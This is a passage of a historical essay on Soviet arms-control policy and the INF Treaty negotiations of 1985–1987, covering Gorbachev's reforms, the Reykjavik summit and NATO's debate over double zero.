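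This made a large difference to the INF talks. If security depends on equal numbers, giving up more missiles than the other side is a defeat, and so is leaving British and French warheads out of the count. Neither matters much if security depends on being able to retaliate, because the Soviet Union would still have thousands of strategic warheads. Moscow applied the same reasoning when the United States exceeded the SALT II limit in late 1986. Bessmertnykh, by then a deputy foreign minister, said the extra bombers were not enough to upset parity.

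Most senior officers avoided the phrase or redefined it. They argued that a sufficient force was one equal to the enemy's, which left policy unchanged. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, worried that making better televisions and washing machines now would lead to worse tanks later. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, adopted the concept in May 1987, but the CIA thought the dispute over its meaning was really about funding.

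### The abolition plan of January 1986

Akhromeyev was nevertheless responsible for the most radical Soviet proposal of the period. In the spring of 1985 he told Korniyenko that he and General Nikolai Chervov, who handled treaties for the General Staff, were secretly preparing a programme to eliminate all nuclear weapons. They had a draft by midsummer but held it back until after the Geneva summit, when they thought Gorbachev would be most receptive. Chervov took it to Gorbachev, who was on holiday, at the end of December, and Gorbachev announced it on 15 January 1986.

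The plan had three stages. In the first, lasting five to eight years, the United States and the Soviet Union would halve their strategic arms and remove all their medium-range missiles from Europe. From 1990 Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and all the nuclear powers would scrap their short-range battlefield weapons and stop testing. They would destroy their remaining nuclear weapons between 1995 and the end of the century. The whole plan depended on a ban on weapons in space. Its first-stage terms for medium-range missiles came close to Reagan's zero option, though only for Europe.

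Akhromeyev's motives were mixed at best. According to Gorbachev's spokesman, Andrei Grachev, cited by the National Security Archive (2016), the drafters thought American acceptance almost impossible and wanted a strong negotiating position and good propaganda. If Washington did accept, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in tanks and troops. This reasoning closely resembles Weinberger's for backing the zero option in 1981.

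Gorbachev took the plan more seriously, and it helped him at home. According to Grachev, he "trapped" his own military, because officers who had proposed abolishing every nuclear weapon could hardly object in principle to giving up some of them. Chernyaev wrote in his diary on 18 January that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race at all costs, believing that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. Chernyaev later dismissed the plan as mainly military propaganda, so even the people close to Gorbachev had no single view of it.

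In Washington, Shultz told the national security adviser, John Poindexter, that the letter was "very different from anything we have seen before", according to the State Department. Reagan wrote in his diary that it would be hard to explain turning it down. Weinberger thought the aim was to kill SDI, and nearly all the allies Reagan consulted opposed abolition. Reagan's reply of 22 February dealt only with the missiles in Europe. Gorbachev concluded that the Americans had brushed him off, but those missiles were now the one part of his plan that both governments could discuss in detail.

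### Chernobyl and the Rust flight

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The authorities had to mobilise troops and resettle people on a scale that reminded many officials of the Second World War. Zubok argues that the accident had the opposite effect on these officials from the war. The memory of the German invasion had justified secrecy and large armies for forty years, but neither helped against fallout. Shevardnadze later said the accident "tore the blindfold from our eyes".

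Gorbachev also used Chernobyl in an argument about deterrence. He told Richard Nixon, who was visiting Moscow, that a weaker country could detonate its nuclear weapons on its own soil and slowly kill its enemy along with itself, so an arms build-up gained nothing. The accident happened three months after the abolition plan, so it cannot explain the plan. It probably did more to loosen attitudes to secrecy. In the following months, Moscow accepted on-site inspection of conventional forces at talks in Stockholm, and Gorbachev began looking for a breakthrough on strategic arms.

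The second accident came on 28 May 1987, when Mathias Rust, a West German teenager, flew a single-engine Cessna through hundreds of miles of Soviet airspace and landed next to Red Square. Gorbachev was returning from a Warsaw Pact meeting in East Berlin with the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov. Time's *Soviet Union Welcome to Moscow* reported that Gorbachev called an emergency Politburo meeting that Saturday, and that Sokolov and the head of air defence lost their jobs.

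No Soviet defence minister had been ousted since 1957, according to Time's *Soviet Union Kremlin Prop Wash*. The new minister, Dmitry Yazov, was promoted over twelve more senior commanders. He had no arms control background and no following in the military, so he depended on Gorbachev. Within three weeks, the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Air Defense Leadership Purged* (1987) reported the dismissal of the marshal in charge of Moscow's air defences. The National Security Archive (2008) describes a wider purge of officers known to oppose reform.

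Sokolov's removal mattered to the treaty because he had called a concession on shorter-range missiles a "state crime". But Gorbachev had already made that concession in April, and the Politburo had agreed in February to seek a separate INF deal. Rust's flight made these decisions easier to carry out but did not end the military's resistance, and even Yazov continued to equate sufficiency with parity.

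### Why Soviet policy changed

The Pershing II is the best evidence for those who credit American pressure. In the summer of 1986, a group of Soviet military experts reported on the danger from American missiles in Europe and proposed giving up the SS-20s to get them removed. Gorbachev promised to support them against objections from the military establishment. Without the 1983 NATO deployment, there would have been nothing to trade for the SS-20s, and it is hard to see why any Soviet leader would have scrapped them unilaterally.

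The case for SDI as a cause is weaker. Before Reykjavik, Gorbachev warned the Politburo that in a new arms race "we will lose it, because we are at the limit of our capabilities". The CIA believed that a full set of countermeasures could push Soviet defence spending to unprecedented levels. But Soviet designers, who narrowed 200 possible responses to 30, estimated that these would cost only 10% as much as the American programme. Their estimate was probably too optimistic, and they wanted money for their own projects, but Zubok finds no sign of panic.

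The timing is a bigger problem for the claim that SDI forced the Soviet concessions. If it had, the largest ones should have come when Moscow was most afraid of SDI. That fear was the reason for the package, which held up an INF agreement. Gorbachev suggested to the Politburo in March 1986 that they "just stop being afraid" of SDI, but he did not untie the package until early 1987, almost a year later. Savranskaya and Blanton find that the fear had faded by then.

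Economic decline explains the message at Minsk, the appeal of reasonable sufficiency and the general wish for calmer relations, but it does less to explain why the change came when it did. Growth had been slowing since the mid-1970s. Gorbachev's predecessors responded by holding down arms purchases, and in 1984 they demoted the chief of the General Staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, after he pressed too hard for more money, but they also walked out of the INF talks. Gorbachev's concessions did not bring quick savings either. American intelligence estimated that Soviet military spending rose by 3% after inflation in 1988, the year after he signed the treaty.

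The ideas of Gorbachev and the advisers he promoted better explain the unequal terms. Before Reykjavik, without consulting the military, he dropped the demand to count British and French forces. Financial pressure alone would not have required this concession, which generals focused on warhead counts had resisted for years. He also seems to have had a horror of nuclear weapons. By his own account, during a drill simulating an American attack, he refused to press the button "even for training purposes".

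Much of this evidence comes from memoirs and interviews, in which Gorbachev and his allies had reason to make themselves look far-sighted. The ideas were also not theirs alone. The General Staff wrote the abolition plan, and Zubok notes that Politburo conservatives supported nuclear disarmament too. Despite his new thinking, Gorbachev still insisted on the package at Reykjavik in October 1986.

Western visitors and scientists had some influence, though it is easy to exaggerate. The clearest case is verification. Moscow let a private American team set up equipment to monitor its nuclear test site despite objections from the military. In March 1987, when Gorbachev had already agreed to negotiate an INF treaty separately from strategic and space weapons, the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told him that the Soviet armies in Europe frightened people who remembered the invasions of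 Hungary and Czechoslovakia. He repeated the point in Politburo discussions of military doctrine.

The physicist Andrei Sakharov, just back from internal exile, had called at a Moscow forum in February for a separate INF deal, and had discussed the idea with two American scientists. The American historian Frances FitzGerald credits his speech with breaking the deadlock. Savranskaya and Blanton disagree, because the internal documents point to other people, above all Yakovlev, whose memorandum that month dealt mainly with American politics. They do think two Soviet scientists, Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, helped persuade Gorbachev that SDI would not work. American physicists had been saying so for years, but according to *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, Kataev later regretted that Soviet specialists had paid them too little attention.

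Historians who have worked in the Soviet records put most weight on Gorbachev's role. Savranskaya and Blanton present INF as a story of learning and growing trust, in which he came to see unequal cuts as a step towards ending the Cold War. Zubok considers Gorbachev's personality and plans for domestic reform at least as important as outside pressure. Both accounts allow for American influence, and a War on the Rocks essay that draws on American documents calls Reagan's ambition and Nitze's bureaucratic skill essential as well.

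The order of events supports the emphasis on Gorbachev. Any Soviet leader in 1985 would have wanted the Pershings removed and the defence budget under control, but Gromyko and the General Staff had wanted the same things and had held out for better terms. It is harder to say how long they would have continued to hold out, because the General Staff's archives and the recommendations of Velikhov's commission on SDI are still closed. The military's side of the argument comes mostly from officers who wrote about it after they had lost.

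## Reykjavik, October 1986: agreement on missiles, collapse over missile defence

Gorbachev asked for the Reykjavik meeting because the talks in Geneva had stalled. By his count, the negotiators had gone through 50 or 100 variants. On 15 September 1986 he wrote to Reagan proposing a brief private meeting in Iceland or London, and complained that the two governments had not come "an inch closer" to an arms reduction agreement. Reagan chose Iceland, which he thought better suited to a private conversation. According to *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), he agreed to meet only if Moscow first freed 25 people, among them the dissident Yuri Orlov and Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist whom the Soviet authorities had accused of spying.

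### What each side brought

On 4 October Gorbachev told the officials preparing his proposals that he wanted a position with "breakthrough potential". It had to take American interests into account and put strategic arms ahead of nuclear testing. He still ultimately aimed to abolish nuclear weapons, as in his plan of January 1986. He saw value in making concessions, though his Politburo colleagues warned him not to use the word "concessions" in the negotiations. On 8 October he told the Politburo that he might give way on intermediate-range missiles and on British and French forces, and that the meeting could still fail.

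The Americans expected much less. Shultz advised Reagan on 2 October to treat Reykjavik as preparation for a later summit in the United States. The best result foreseen in the State Department's briefing book was a limit on ballistic missile warheads between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400. A specialist on the Soviet Union on Reagan's staff predicted that Gorbachev would be "coy" and that the president would have to "smoke" him out.

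Conservatives outside the government were wary of the summit. Three days before it began, Weinrod and Tsypkin (1986) argued in a Heritage Foundation paper, *The Dangers of Overselling the Mini-Summit*, that Gorbachev was good at making Soviet policies look progressive but had changed nothing of substance. Reagan brought up such critics in the last hour of the talks.

### Saturday, 11 October

Gorbachev read out his proposals on the first morning. According to the White House record, he offered to halve strategic arms, with substantial cuts in the heavy land-based missiles that most worried Washington. He also dropped the Soviet demand that American missiles and aircraft around Europe count as strategic, which had blocked progress since 1985. On INF, he proposed removing all American and Soviet medium-range missiles from Europe without restricting British and French forces. The two countries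 would negotiate later on medium-range missiles in Asia. They would also freeze missiles with ranges under 1,000 km, then negotiate on them.

In return, Gorbachev wanted both countries to promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for at least ten years and to confine research on space weapons to laboratories. He also asked for negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests. He would accept any form of verification, including on-site inspection.

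Reagan welcomed much of this but objected to leaving the Asian missiles for later, because the SS-20 was mobile and the Soviet Union could move it back towards Europe. He also offered a new treaty on missile defence that would override parts of the ABM Treaty. If either country wanted to test a defence beyond the ABM Treaty's limits, it would invite the other to watch. If the defence worked, the country that developed it would have to share it, and both countries would eliminate their ballistic missiles before either deployed a defence. Gorbachev replied that he was trying to preserve the ABM Treaty and Reagan was trying to destroy it.

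The American team met over lunch in the embassy's soundproof room. Nitze called the offer "the best Soviet proposal we have received in twenty-five years", according to Shultz's memoirs, which the State Department historians quote. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, agreed that Moscow had conceded a great deal by accepting zero intermediate-range missiles in Europe, but he shared Reagan's worry about those in Asia.

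That afternoon Gorbachev handed Reagan a sheet listing both countries' strategic weapons and suggested cutting every category in half. This would have avoided years of argument over sub-limits. Reagan objected that the Soviet Union had more weapons and would still have more after both sides halved theirs. Gorbachev did not want to leave the matter to experts, who he said had produced the same "porridge" for years, but he agreed that the experts should meet that evening.

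Gorbachev refused to believe that the United States would share SDI. He said the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or milk factories, so giving away its most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others would not receive its benefits.

The experts, led by Nitze and Marshal Akhromeyev, worked through the night until six in the morning, as Edward Rowny, an American negotiator, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. At about two, Akhromeyev offered terms on strategic arms that the Americans could accept. Both countries would reduce their arsenals to the same totals, which met Reagan's objection.

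The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 249* (1986), Reagan's instructions to his negotiators after the summit, reproduces the agreed limits of "approximately 1600" delivery vehicles (long-range missiles and heavy bombers) and "not more than 6000" warheads. The warhead figure understated the real number of weapons because a bomber carrying ordinary bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it held. Each long-range cruise missile on a bomber counted separately. The experts postponed sub-limits and agreed to seek a separate limit on long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea.

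They could not agree on the SS-20s in Asia. The Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov told Nitze that the American position on missile defence required "an exceptional level of trust" and that Moscow could not accept it.

### Sunday morning: terms on INF

Reagan began the second day by returning to the missiles in Asia. He said his allies there and in Europe insisted on a worldwide limit, and he offered to settle for 100 warheads on each side in Europe and 100 on each side elsewhere. Gorbachev was not interested in an interim deal, and asked whether Reagan would accept zero in Europe if they could find an equal number for Asia. After a long argument about British and French weapons, Gorbachev accepted the American figure of 100 warheads on each side outside Europe, with zero in Europe as he had proposed. Reagan agreed, according to the State Department record.

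So the two leaders now had terms for an INF agreement:

- no American or Soviet intermediate-range missiles in Europe;
- 100 Soviet warheads in Asia, or about 33 SS-20s at three warheads each;
- 100 American warheads on American territory;
- no limits on British or French forces;
- a freeze on shorter-range missiles, followed by negotiations.

Gorbachev then said he had made concessions on strategic arms and INF, and asked when the United States would start making some. He said the ABM Treaty would test whether Reagan was ready to compromise. Reagan replied that he could not retreat from his pledge to the American people on SDI. They also failed to agree on nuclear testing, because Gorbachev wanted negotiations on a complete ban from the start, while Reagan would accept a ban only as the eventual goal.

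At this point the INF terms fell through because they were part of a package. Shevardnadze said the two sides could not agree on reductions without an agreed period for staying in the ABM Treaty, and Gorbachev added that his proposals had to be accepted together or not at all. Reagan said the issues should not be linked. He asked whether they were really going to leave with nothing, and Gorbachev said yes.

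The military case for tying INF to missile defence was weak. Moscow had a reason to link SDI to cuts in strategic arms, because a shield over the United States would weaken the Soviet long-range force. But the SS-20s could barely reach American territory, so removing them would have done little to help an American first strike, and removing the Pershing IIs would have made such a strike harder. The link makes more sense as bargaining. Gorbachev had dropped his demand to count British and French forces and accepted a steep cut in Soviet missiles in Asia. If he let Reagan keep those concessions in a separate treaty, he would have less to offer for limits on SDI.

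Washington thought Gorbachev had gone back on his word. The directive told American negotiators to object that the package contradicted a "specific understanding" at the Geneva summit to seek a separate INF agreement. This overstated the American case, since the joint statement had left out the word "separate" and Gorbachev had told Reagan in Geneva that such a deal depended on SDI. His position was consistent, but it kept him from getting an agreement on the missiles his advisers most wanted out of Europe.

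The leaders spent the rest of the morning discussing human rights, radio jamming, Soviet films and unsold American wheat. The summit was due to end then, but Gorbachev suggested that Shultz and Shevardnadze try to find common language over lunch, and he and Reagan agreed to meet again at three.

### The last session

The argument that afternoon was over three texts, which the directive prints in order.

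| | First American text | Soviet text | Last American text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABM Treaty | Limits kept for five years, then for as long as missile cuts stay on schedule | No withdrawal for ten years | No withdrawal for ten years |
| Research and testing | Whatever the treaty permits | No tests of space components in space; laboratory work allowed | Whatever the treaty permits |
| By the end of 1991 | Strategic arms halved | Strategic arms halved | Strategic arms halved |
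| By the end of 1996 | No offensive ballistic missiles | No strategic arms | No offensive ballistic missiles |
| After ten years | Either side may deploy defences | Not stated; Gorbachev offered to add a promise of further negotiations | Either side may deploy defences unless both agree otherwise |

The two sides agreed on the ten-year period fairly easily. Before the summit, Washington had proposed five years and Moscow fifteen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*. Reagan described his offer as ten and a half years, because a country leaving the ABM Treaty had to give six months' notice.

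Gorbachev noticed a second difference after an hour's break, when Reagan read out the last American text. Both countries would halve all their strategic arms in the first five years, but in the next five they would abolish only ballistic missiles, leaving bombers and cruise missiles. This favoured the United States, which was stronger in both, whereas the Soviet Union had most of its strategic warheads on ballistic missiles. Reagan had defended the distinction the day before, arguing that ballistic missiles strike within minutes and cannot be called back, while bombers are slow and have to get past air defences.

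The Soviet text also had a gap. Shultz pointed out that "strategic" arms did not include short-range ballistic missiles, so abolishing strategic arms would leave those missiles in place. Reagan said he had heard during the break that the Soviets were mainly interested in ballistic missiles, and Gorbachev told him this was wrong. They tried adding the word "strategic" to the American text and then taking it out.

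To clear up the confusion, Reagan asked whether they meant to get rid of everything, including cruise missiles and battlefield weapons. He said it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." Reagan suggested that the negotiators in Geneva draft a treaty for Gorbachev to sign in the United States. Gorbachev agreed and turned at once to the ABM Treaty.

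Gorbachev asked whether the Americans had left out the word "laboratory" on purpose, and Reagan said they had. Both leaders were promising to obey the ABM Treaty for ten years, but they disagreed about what it allowed. Reagan read it broadly, as allowing the United States to develop and test parts of SDI outdoors. Gorbachev feared that this reading would let Washington spend the decade testing a complete system in space while claiming to comply. He would allow mock-ups and prototypes if they stayed indoors. Reagan answered that researchers must at some point "go outdoors to try out what has been done in the lab".

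Reagan's best argument was that by the end of the ten years neither country would have any missiles, so a defence could threaten nobody and would protect both against a future "madman". He compared it to keeping gas masks after a ban on poison gas. Gorbachev complained that he had heard about the gas masks ten times. He was more worried about the period before the missiles were gone, as Gromyko had been when arguing with Shultz in January 1985.

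Reagan proposed leaving the question of permitted research until Gorbachev's visit to Washington. Gorbachev replied, "But without that there's no package," according to the Soviet record (translated by the US government's FBIS as *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks*, 1993).

They then talked mostly about domestic politics. Reagan said that right-wing critics were "kicking his brains out" and that giving way on SDI would hurt him badly. He asked Gorbachev to accept the American wording as a personal favour. Gorbachev said he could have understood a request to buy more American grain, but that people would call him a fool if he went home having agreed to tests in space. Each accused the other of wrecking a historic agreement over one word.

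The word "laboratory" mattered less to SDI than either leader implied. Matlock, who attended the summit, later argued that the programme was at too early a stage for a laboratory limit to slow it much. Gorbachev had told Reagan on Saturday that SDI was "not of military concern" to the Soviet Union, but by Sunday evening he was saying it could destroy the Soviet nuclear force.

There may also have been room for a compromise that nobody explored. Near the end, Gorbachev said he would sign "in two minutes" if Reagan agreed to ban tests in space. Taken literally, that would have left the Americans free to test on the ground and in the air. In the American record, he immediately returns to the laboratory clause. In the Soviet version, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, he does not repeat that clause, although he had insisted earlier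 that nothing should leave the laboratory for the atmosphere or space. Reagan did not ask whether he meant to ban only tests in space or all tests outside the laboratory.

The American and Soviet records also end differently. In the American notes, Reagan stands up, the two men gather their papers, and Gorbachev sends his regards to Nancy Reagan. In the Soviet transcript, Reagan says, "I think you didn't want to achieve an agreement anyway", and adds that he does not know when they will have another chance. Savranskaya and Blanton find no direct contradictions between the two sets of records, so both are good evidence for the rest of the argument.

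### Allies and critics

At his press conference Gorbachev blamed SDI but said the Geneva talks would continue. "Let us not despair," he told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). In Moscow two days later he accused Reagan of "a caveman outlook" and described the summit to the Politburo as a breakthrough. The White House convinced most Americans that the meeting had been a great success, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media.

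NATO governments and defence experts were astonished that Reagan had been ready to give up nuclear deterrence without consulting them or Congress. He had known and defended his allies' views on INF, but abolition conflicted with NATO's reliance on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies in Europe. West European governments had begun taking in Pershing II and cruise missiles only three years before Reagan offered to abolish all nuclear weapons.

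American officials soon backed away from the idea. A directive that Reagan signed on 3 November kept the goal of eliminating ballistic missiles but left out what he and Shultz had said to Gorbachev about eliminating all nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, resisted even the smaller goal, saying it would require large increases in spending on conventional forces.

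In February 1987 a group from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, visited Moscow and told Akhromeyev that it opposed both versions. Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, was one of two members who pointed to Soviet superiority in conventional weapons, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The group also argued that Congress would never have ratified either version. Akhromeyev had a fair reply on conventional weapons, since Moscow had proposed in June 1986 to cut conventional forces in Europe by 25% and had received no answer.

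### A missed chance or a useful failure

Critics of SDI saw Reykjavik as a disaster. The Nation's *Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev Meet in Reykjavik, Iceland, to Negotiate Disarmament*, which reprints a 1986 editorial, accused the administration of throwing away "the only substantial cuts in the history of nuclear weaponry" to save SDI. The transcripts partly support this view. Both leaders said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but they failed to agree on a restriction that might have done SDI little harm.

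Moscow also softened its position. By 30 October the Politburo was discussing an offer to allow SDI tests in the air and on ground ranges, though still not in space. Reagan had refused to rule out tests in space, so Savranskaya and Blanton seem to overstate the shift when they conclude that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formulation. When Shevardnadze brought new proposals on permitted research to Shultz in November, Shultz would not discuss them. Within weeks the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran and the use of the profits to fund Nicaraguan rebels, had weakened Reagan and forced out Poindexter, who had tried to keep the Reykjavik proposals alive.

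Savranskaya and Blanton also think that if Gorbachev had accepted the offer to share SDI, Washington would have come under pressure to deliver, with the public in favour and much of the American military and foreign policy establishment against. Gorbachev might have gained a good deal by accepting, but the abolition of nuclear weapons would probably still have failed. The two leaders spent only a few sentences on abolition and never put it into a joint text. They had no plan for Britain, France and China beyond Reagan's hope that those countries would follow. The Joint Chiefs and the allies objected as soon as they heard of the idea, and a treaty would have needed 67 votes in the Senate.

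The strategic cuts lost at Reykjavik had been more realistic. The experts had agreed on the main numbers overnight, but the two countries took almost five more years to conclude a START treaty. Gorbachev signed it in July 1991 with Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush.

The argument that Reykjavik was a useful failure rests on the concessions that survived it. In *Reykjavik Summit*, Garthoff calls the exchanges on strategic arms a breakthrough in retrospect. On INF, Gorbachev had accepted zero in Europe, a low worldwide limit and on-site inspection, and had dropped his demand that British and French weapons be counted. In the last session he threatened to forget everything they had discussed, but on 17 November he told Chernyaev that "we cannot go below Reykjavik". In a directive of early 1987, published by the Office of the Historian, Reagan acknowledged that the summit had substantially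 narrowed the differences, but called the package "a major step backward".

But the summit did not make an INF treaty inevitable. Akhromeyev was still defending the package in February 1987, and the INF terms were of no use until Moscow dropped the package later that month. The terms also changed after Reykjavik. If the two leaders had signed what they agreed that Sunday morning, each country would have kept 100 intermediate-range warheads, and the Soviet Union would have kept its shorter-range missiles under a freeze. The treaty of December 1987 eliminated both classes of missile.

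## The negotiations of 1987: from a separate missile deal to signature

Gorbachev insisted on the package for four months after Reykjavik, then dropped it at the end of February 1987. The two governments finished the INF Treaty a little over nine months later, and its terms became broader during the talks.

### Untying the package

On 25 February Yakovlev sent Gorbachev a long memorandum about a recent visit by Kissinger and other Americans from the Council on Foreign Relations. According to the National Security Archive, he based his case for a separate INF deal mainly on American politics. He argued that the right was strong in Washington, the Iran-Contra scandal had badly weakened Reagan, and Reagan had less than two years left in office. If Gorbachev wanted a strategic arms treaty with this president, he had to sign one on INF first, and soon. Yakovlev thought that only a large Soviet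 offer would get the weakened administration to negotiate seriously.

Yakovlev also had Western Europe in mind. The Soviet Union was about to end its moratorium on nuclear tests, and it set off the first explosion the next day. He expected renewed testing to damage the reputation of Gorbachev's reforms there, and thought an announcement on missiles would make up for some of the harm.

The Politburo met on 26 February. In the National Security Archive's notes of the session, *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, Gromyko is the first to suggest taking the SS-20s out of the package, which he had presented to Shultz two years earlier. He called it "a step backwards", but one taken under new conditions. Yegor Ligachev, the party's second-ranking official, said Soviet defence would be no weaker and the country would gain a lot in public opinion. When he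 asked what they stood to lose, Gorbachev answered, "We need SS-20s to delay the deployment of SDI."

Sokolov, the defence minister, reminded the meeting of the British and French missiles, and Gorbachev told him there would be no war with Britain or France. Gorbachev also asked whether they could trade the missiles for an agreement on Afghanistan. Dobrynin said the Americans wanted neither. Shevardnadze argued that Moscow had to do something to compensate for its test explosion. By the end Gorbachev had come round and said "let's untie the package".

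According to the National Security Archive's commentary, Gorbachev argued strongly for the decision and every member supported it, including Sokolov. In the notes, however, Gorbachev wavers and Sokolov's only recorded remark is an objection. The commentary also suggests that the leaders had probably settled the matter privately beforehand, so some of the hesitation may have been for the record. Nobody in the notes says that the Soviet Union needs the SS-20s to defend itself.

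Gorbachev had planned the announcement for mid-March but made it on 28 February. He offered to sign a treaty removing the missiles from Europe "without delay", according to HISTORY.com's *Gorbachev calls for nuclear weapons treaty* (2009). The Reykjavik terms were the starting point.

### Shultz in Moscow

Shultz went to Moscow in mid-April, although the Senate had passed a resolution urging him to stay home because of a spying scandal involving the Marines who guarded the American embassy. The scandal later turned out to rest on coerced confessions.

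The main gap in the Reykjavik terms was shorter-range missiles, with ranges of 500 to 1,000 km. If a treaty left them out, the Soviet Union could scrap its SS-20s and aim shorter-range missiles at West Germany instead. The Soviet Union had hundreds of them and the United States had none in service. Shultz therefore wanted the United States to have the right to match whatever number the Soviet Union kept. On 10 April, Gorbachev had proposed freezing these missiles and then cutting them. Four days later he told Shultz that the number should be zero, and that a right to match made no sense if there was nothing to match. According to the State Department record, Shultz said that this was the one INF question left and that the United States owed an answer, but would have to consult its allies.

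Shultz also asked that the treaty cover the SS-23, a new, highly mobile missile that the Soviets called the Oka. Moscow put its range at 400 km, below the treaty's lower limit. Shultz said that if the Soviet Union did not count it, the United States would have to deploy something similar in Europe. Gorbachev complained several times that the Americans were extracting concessions and not treating his country as a great power. Shultz replied, "I'm weeping for you." Gorbachev agreed to include the missile.

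He did so without the military. Akhromeyev normally attended every meeting on INF, but he was not invited to this part of the conversation. By the time he arrived, the subject was strategic arms, and nobody told him what he had missed. The next day's press coverage made it look as though he had been there throughout. Savranskaya and Blanton checked the transcripts and found that he was absent from the discussion of these weapons, although Shevardnadze later wrote in his memoirs that the marshal had sat beside Gorbachev during that discussion.

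Gorbachev was hardly more open with the Politburo. On 16 April he called the talks with Shultz "good but empty" and said nothing about the SS-23. He did not tell his colleagues about it until 9 July.

Soviet officers resented this concession more than any other in the treaty, and their memoirs usually say it gave up a missile that the treaty did not cover. But an October 1987 paper, prepared for the committee that settled Soviet arms control policy, gave the missile's real range, in a modified version, as up to 600 km. The paper advised against telling the Americans. It suggested insisting on the tested range of 400 km and proposing that the treaty's lower limit be reduced to match, which would also have covered a planned American missile, the Lance-2. The limit stayed at 500 km. Shultz's demand was therefore more reasonable than the official Soviet figure made it look, though nothing in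 these accounts indicates that he knew this.

### NATO and the second zero

Washington now had to find out whether its allies would accept double zero, and several disliked it. They had supported the zero option for six years, some believing that Moscow would never agree to it. Time's *Now Super Zero* described Gorbachev as "the man who keeps saying yes" and quoted Oscar Wilde on the gods who punish people by answering their prayers.

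Shultz told the allies that if they rejected zero, NATO would need shorter-range missiles of its own. The quickest way to get them was to convert the Pershing II into a "Pershing IB" by removing its second stage. The West German government could hardly accept this, because it would have kept the most unpopular missile in the country on German soil. Bonn had also spent years assuring the public that the Pershing II could not reach Moscow. If engineers could shorten its range so easily, people would assume they could lengthen it too.

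The objections to double zero came from NATO's strategy of "flexible response". The alliance wanted a series of steps between fighting with tanks and launching strategic missiles at Soviet cities, including some that used weapons able to reach Soviet territory. Without the two classes of missile, most of the nuclear weapons left on land in Europe would have ranges under 500 km and, if used, would explode in East or West Germany. West German conservatives used the slogan "the shorter the range, the deader the Germans". They also pointed out that Soviet superiority in conventional forces would matter more once the missiles were gone.

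Foreign Minister Genscher and his Free Democrats replied that Moscow would have to destroy far more missiles than NATO, and that the West could hardly turn down what it had been demanding since 1981. Most West Germans agreed with them. In the volume edited by Gassert and colleagues, Tim Geiger shows that Chancellor Helmut Kohl was caught between Genscher and his own Christian Democrats, and leaned towards a low but equal number of shorter-range missiles. The National Security Archive describes Kohl as the NATO leader most in favour of double zero, but that description fits Genscher much better.

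The conservatives sought support abroad but found little. Thatcher had told Kohl in March that Britain would honour the first zero but not accept a second. In mid-May her defence secretary endorsed both, subject to conditions, which left West Germany as the main obstacle. Geiger attributes the reversal mainly to the British election in June. In France the conservative government disliked double zero, but President François Mitterrand made clear that he was in charge of foreign policy and would not oppose the proposal.

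On 15 May, without consulting Genscher or the allies, Kohl's office proposed that the Geneva talks cover all weapons with ranges from zero to 1,000 km. The next morning some newspapers reported that Kohl opposed the zero option, and others reported that he wanted a total zero. On 17 May his party lost its absolute majority in Rhineland-Palatinate, and on 1 June his coalition accepted double zero.

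This left the weapons with ranges below 500 km. NATO had 88 launchers for Lance missiles, and the Warsaw Pact had about sixteen times as many launchers in this category. Kohl wanted negotiations to reduce them. Thatcher wanted a "firebreak", a point at which nuclear disarmament in Europe would stop, and she wanted to modernise the weapons that remained. They argued about this at dinner during the Venice economic summit on 8 June. Reagan agreed with Kohl that disarmament should go further, but said that chemical weapons and conventional forces had to come first. NATO's foreign ministers then approved double zero at their meeting in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 June.

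### The last hundred warheads and the German Pershings

The Reykjavik terms had also left each side 100 warheads outside Europe. According to the National Security Archive's reading of the transcript, Gorbachev told Shultz in April that he was willing to give these up too, but Shultz had no instructions on the point and seems to have missed the offer. Shevardnadze complained to the Politburo that the Americans wanted to keep their 100 warheads and opposed a global zero. Reagan had asked for a worldwide ban in 1981, so for some weeks in 1987 the Soviets favored the original American position while the Americans resisted it. Gorbachev announced the global double zero in late July.

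His timing had something to do with West Germany. Since the end of April, Soviet negotiators had been demanding that the treaty cover the West German air force's 72 Pershing IA missiles, which had a range of about 750 km. These were awkward to negotiate about because the missiles were German but their warheads were American. Shevardnadze complained that the Americans said they could not discuss German missiles, while the Germans said that the warheads were American and that West Germany was not part of the talks. On 7 July he asked Genscher in Moscow whether a global zero would make it easier for Bonn to give the missiles up voluntarily.

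The Pershing IAs were old and due to go out of service in the early 1990s, but they gave West Germany a share in NATO's nuclear forces. The larger issue was that Washington had always refused to bargain over its allies' weapons in a treaty with Moscow. If it made an exception for Germany, the Soviet Union could again ask to include British and French weapons.

On 18 August Kvitsinsky, now the Soviet ambassador in Bonn, visited Genscher, who was on holiday in the south of France. He warned that the treaty really was in danger and passed on Shevardnadze's private suggestion that Bonn act on its own initiative. On 26 August Kohl announced that West Germany would scrap the missiles once the treaty took effect. Reagan later wrote that he had privately asked Kohl to do this, but according to Geiger the announcement surprised Washington. Kohl had not consulted his Christian Democrats' Bavarian sister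 party either, and it kept its ministers away from the cabinet for some weeks.

Kohl's promise was a unilateral declaration, so it stayed out of the treaty. The Soviets got the West German missiles removed, and the Americans could still say that they had not negotiated about an ally's forces.

### The autumn

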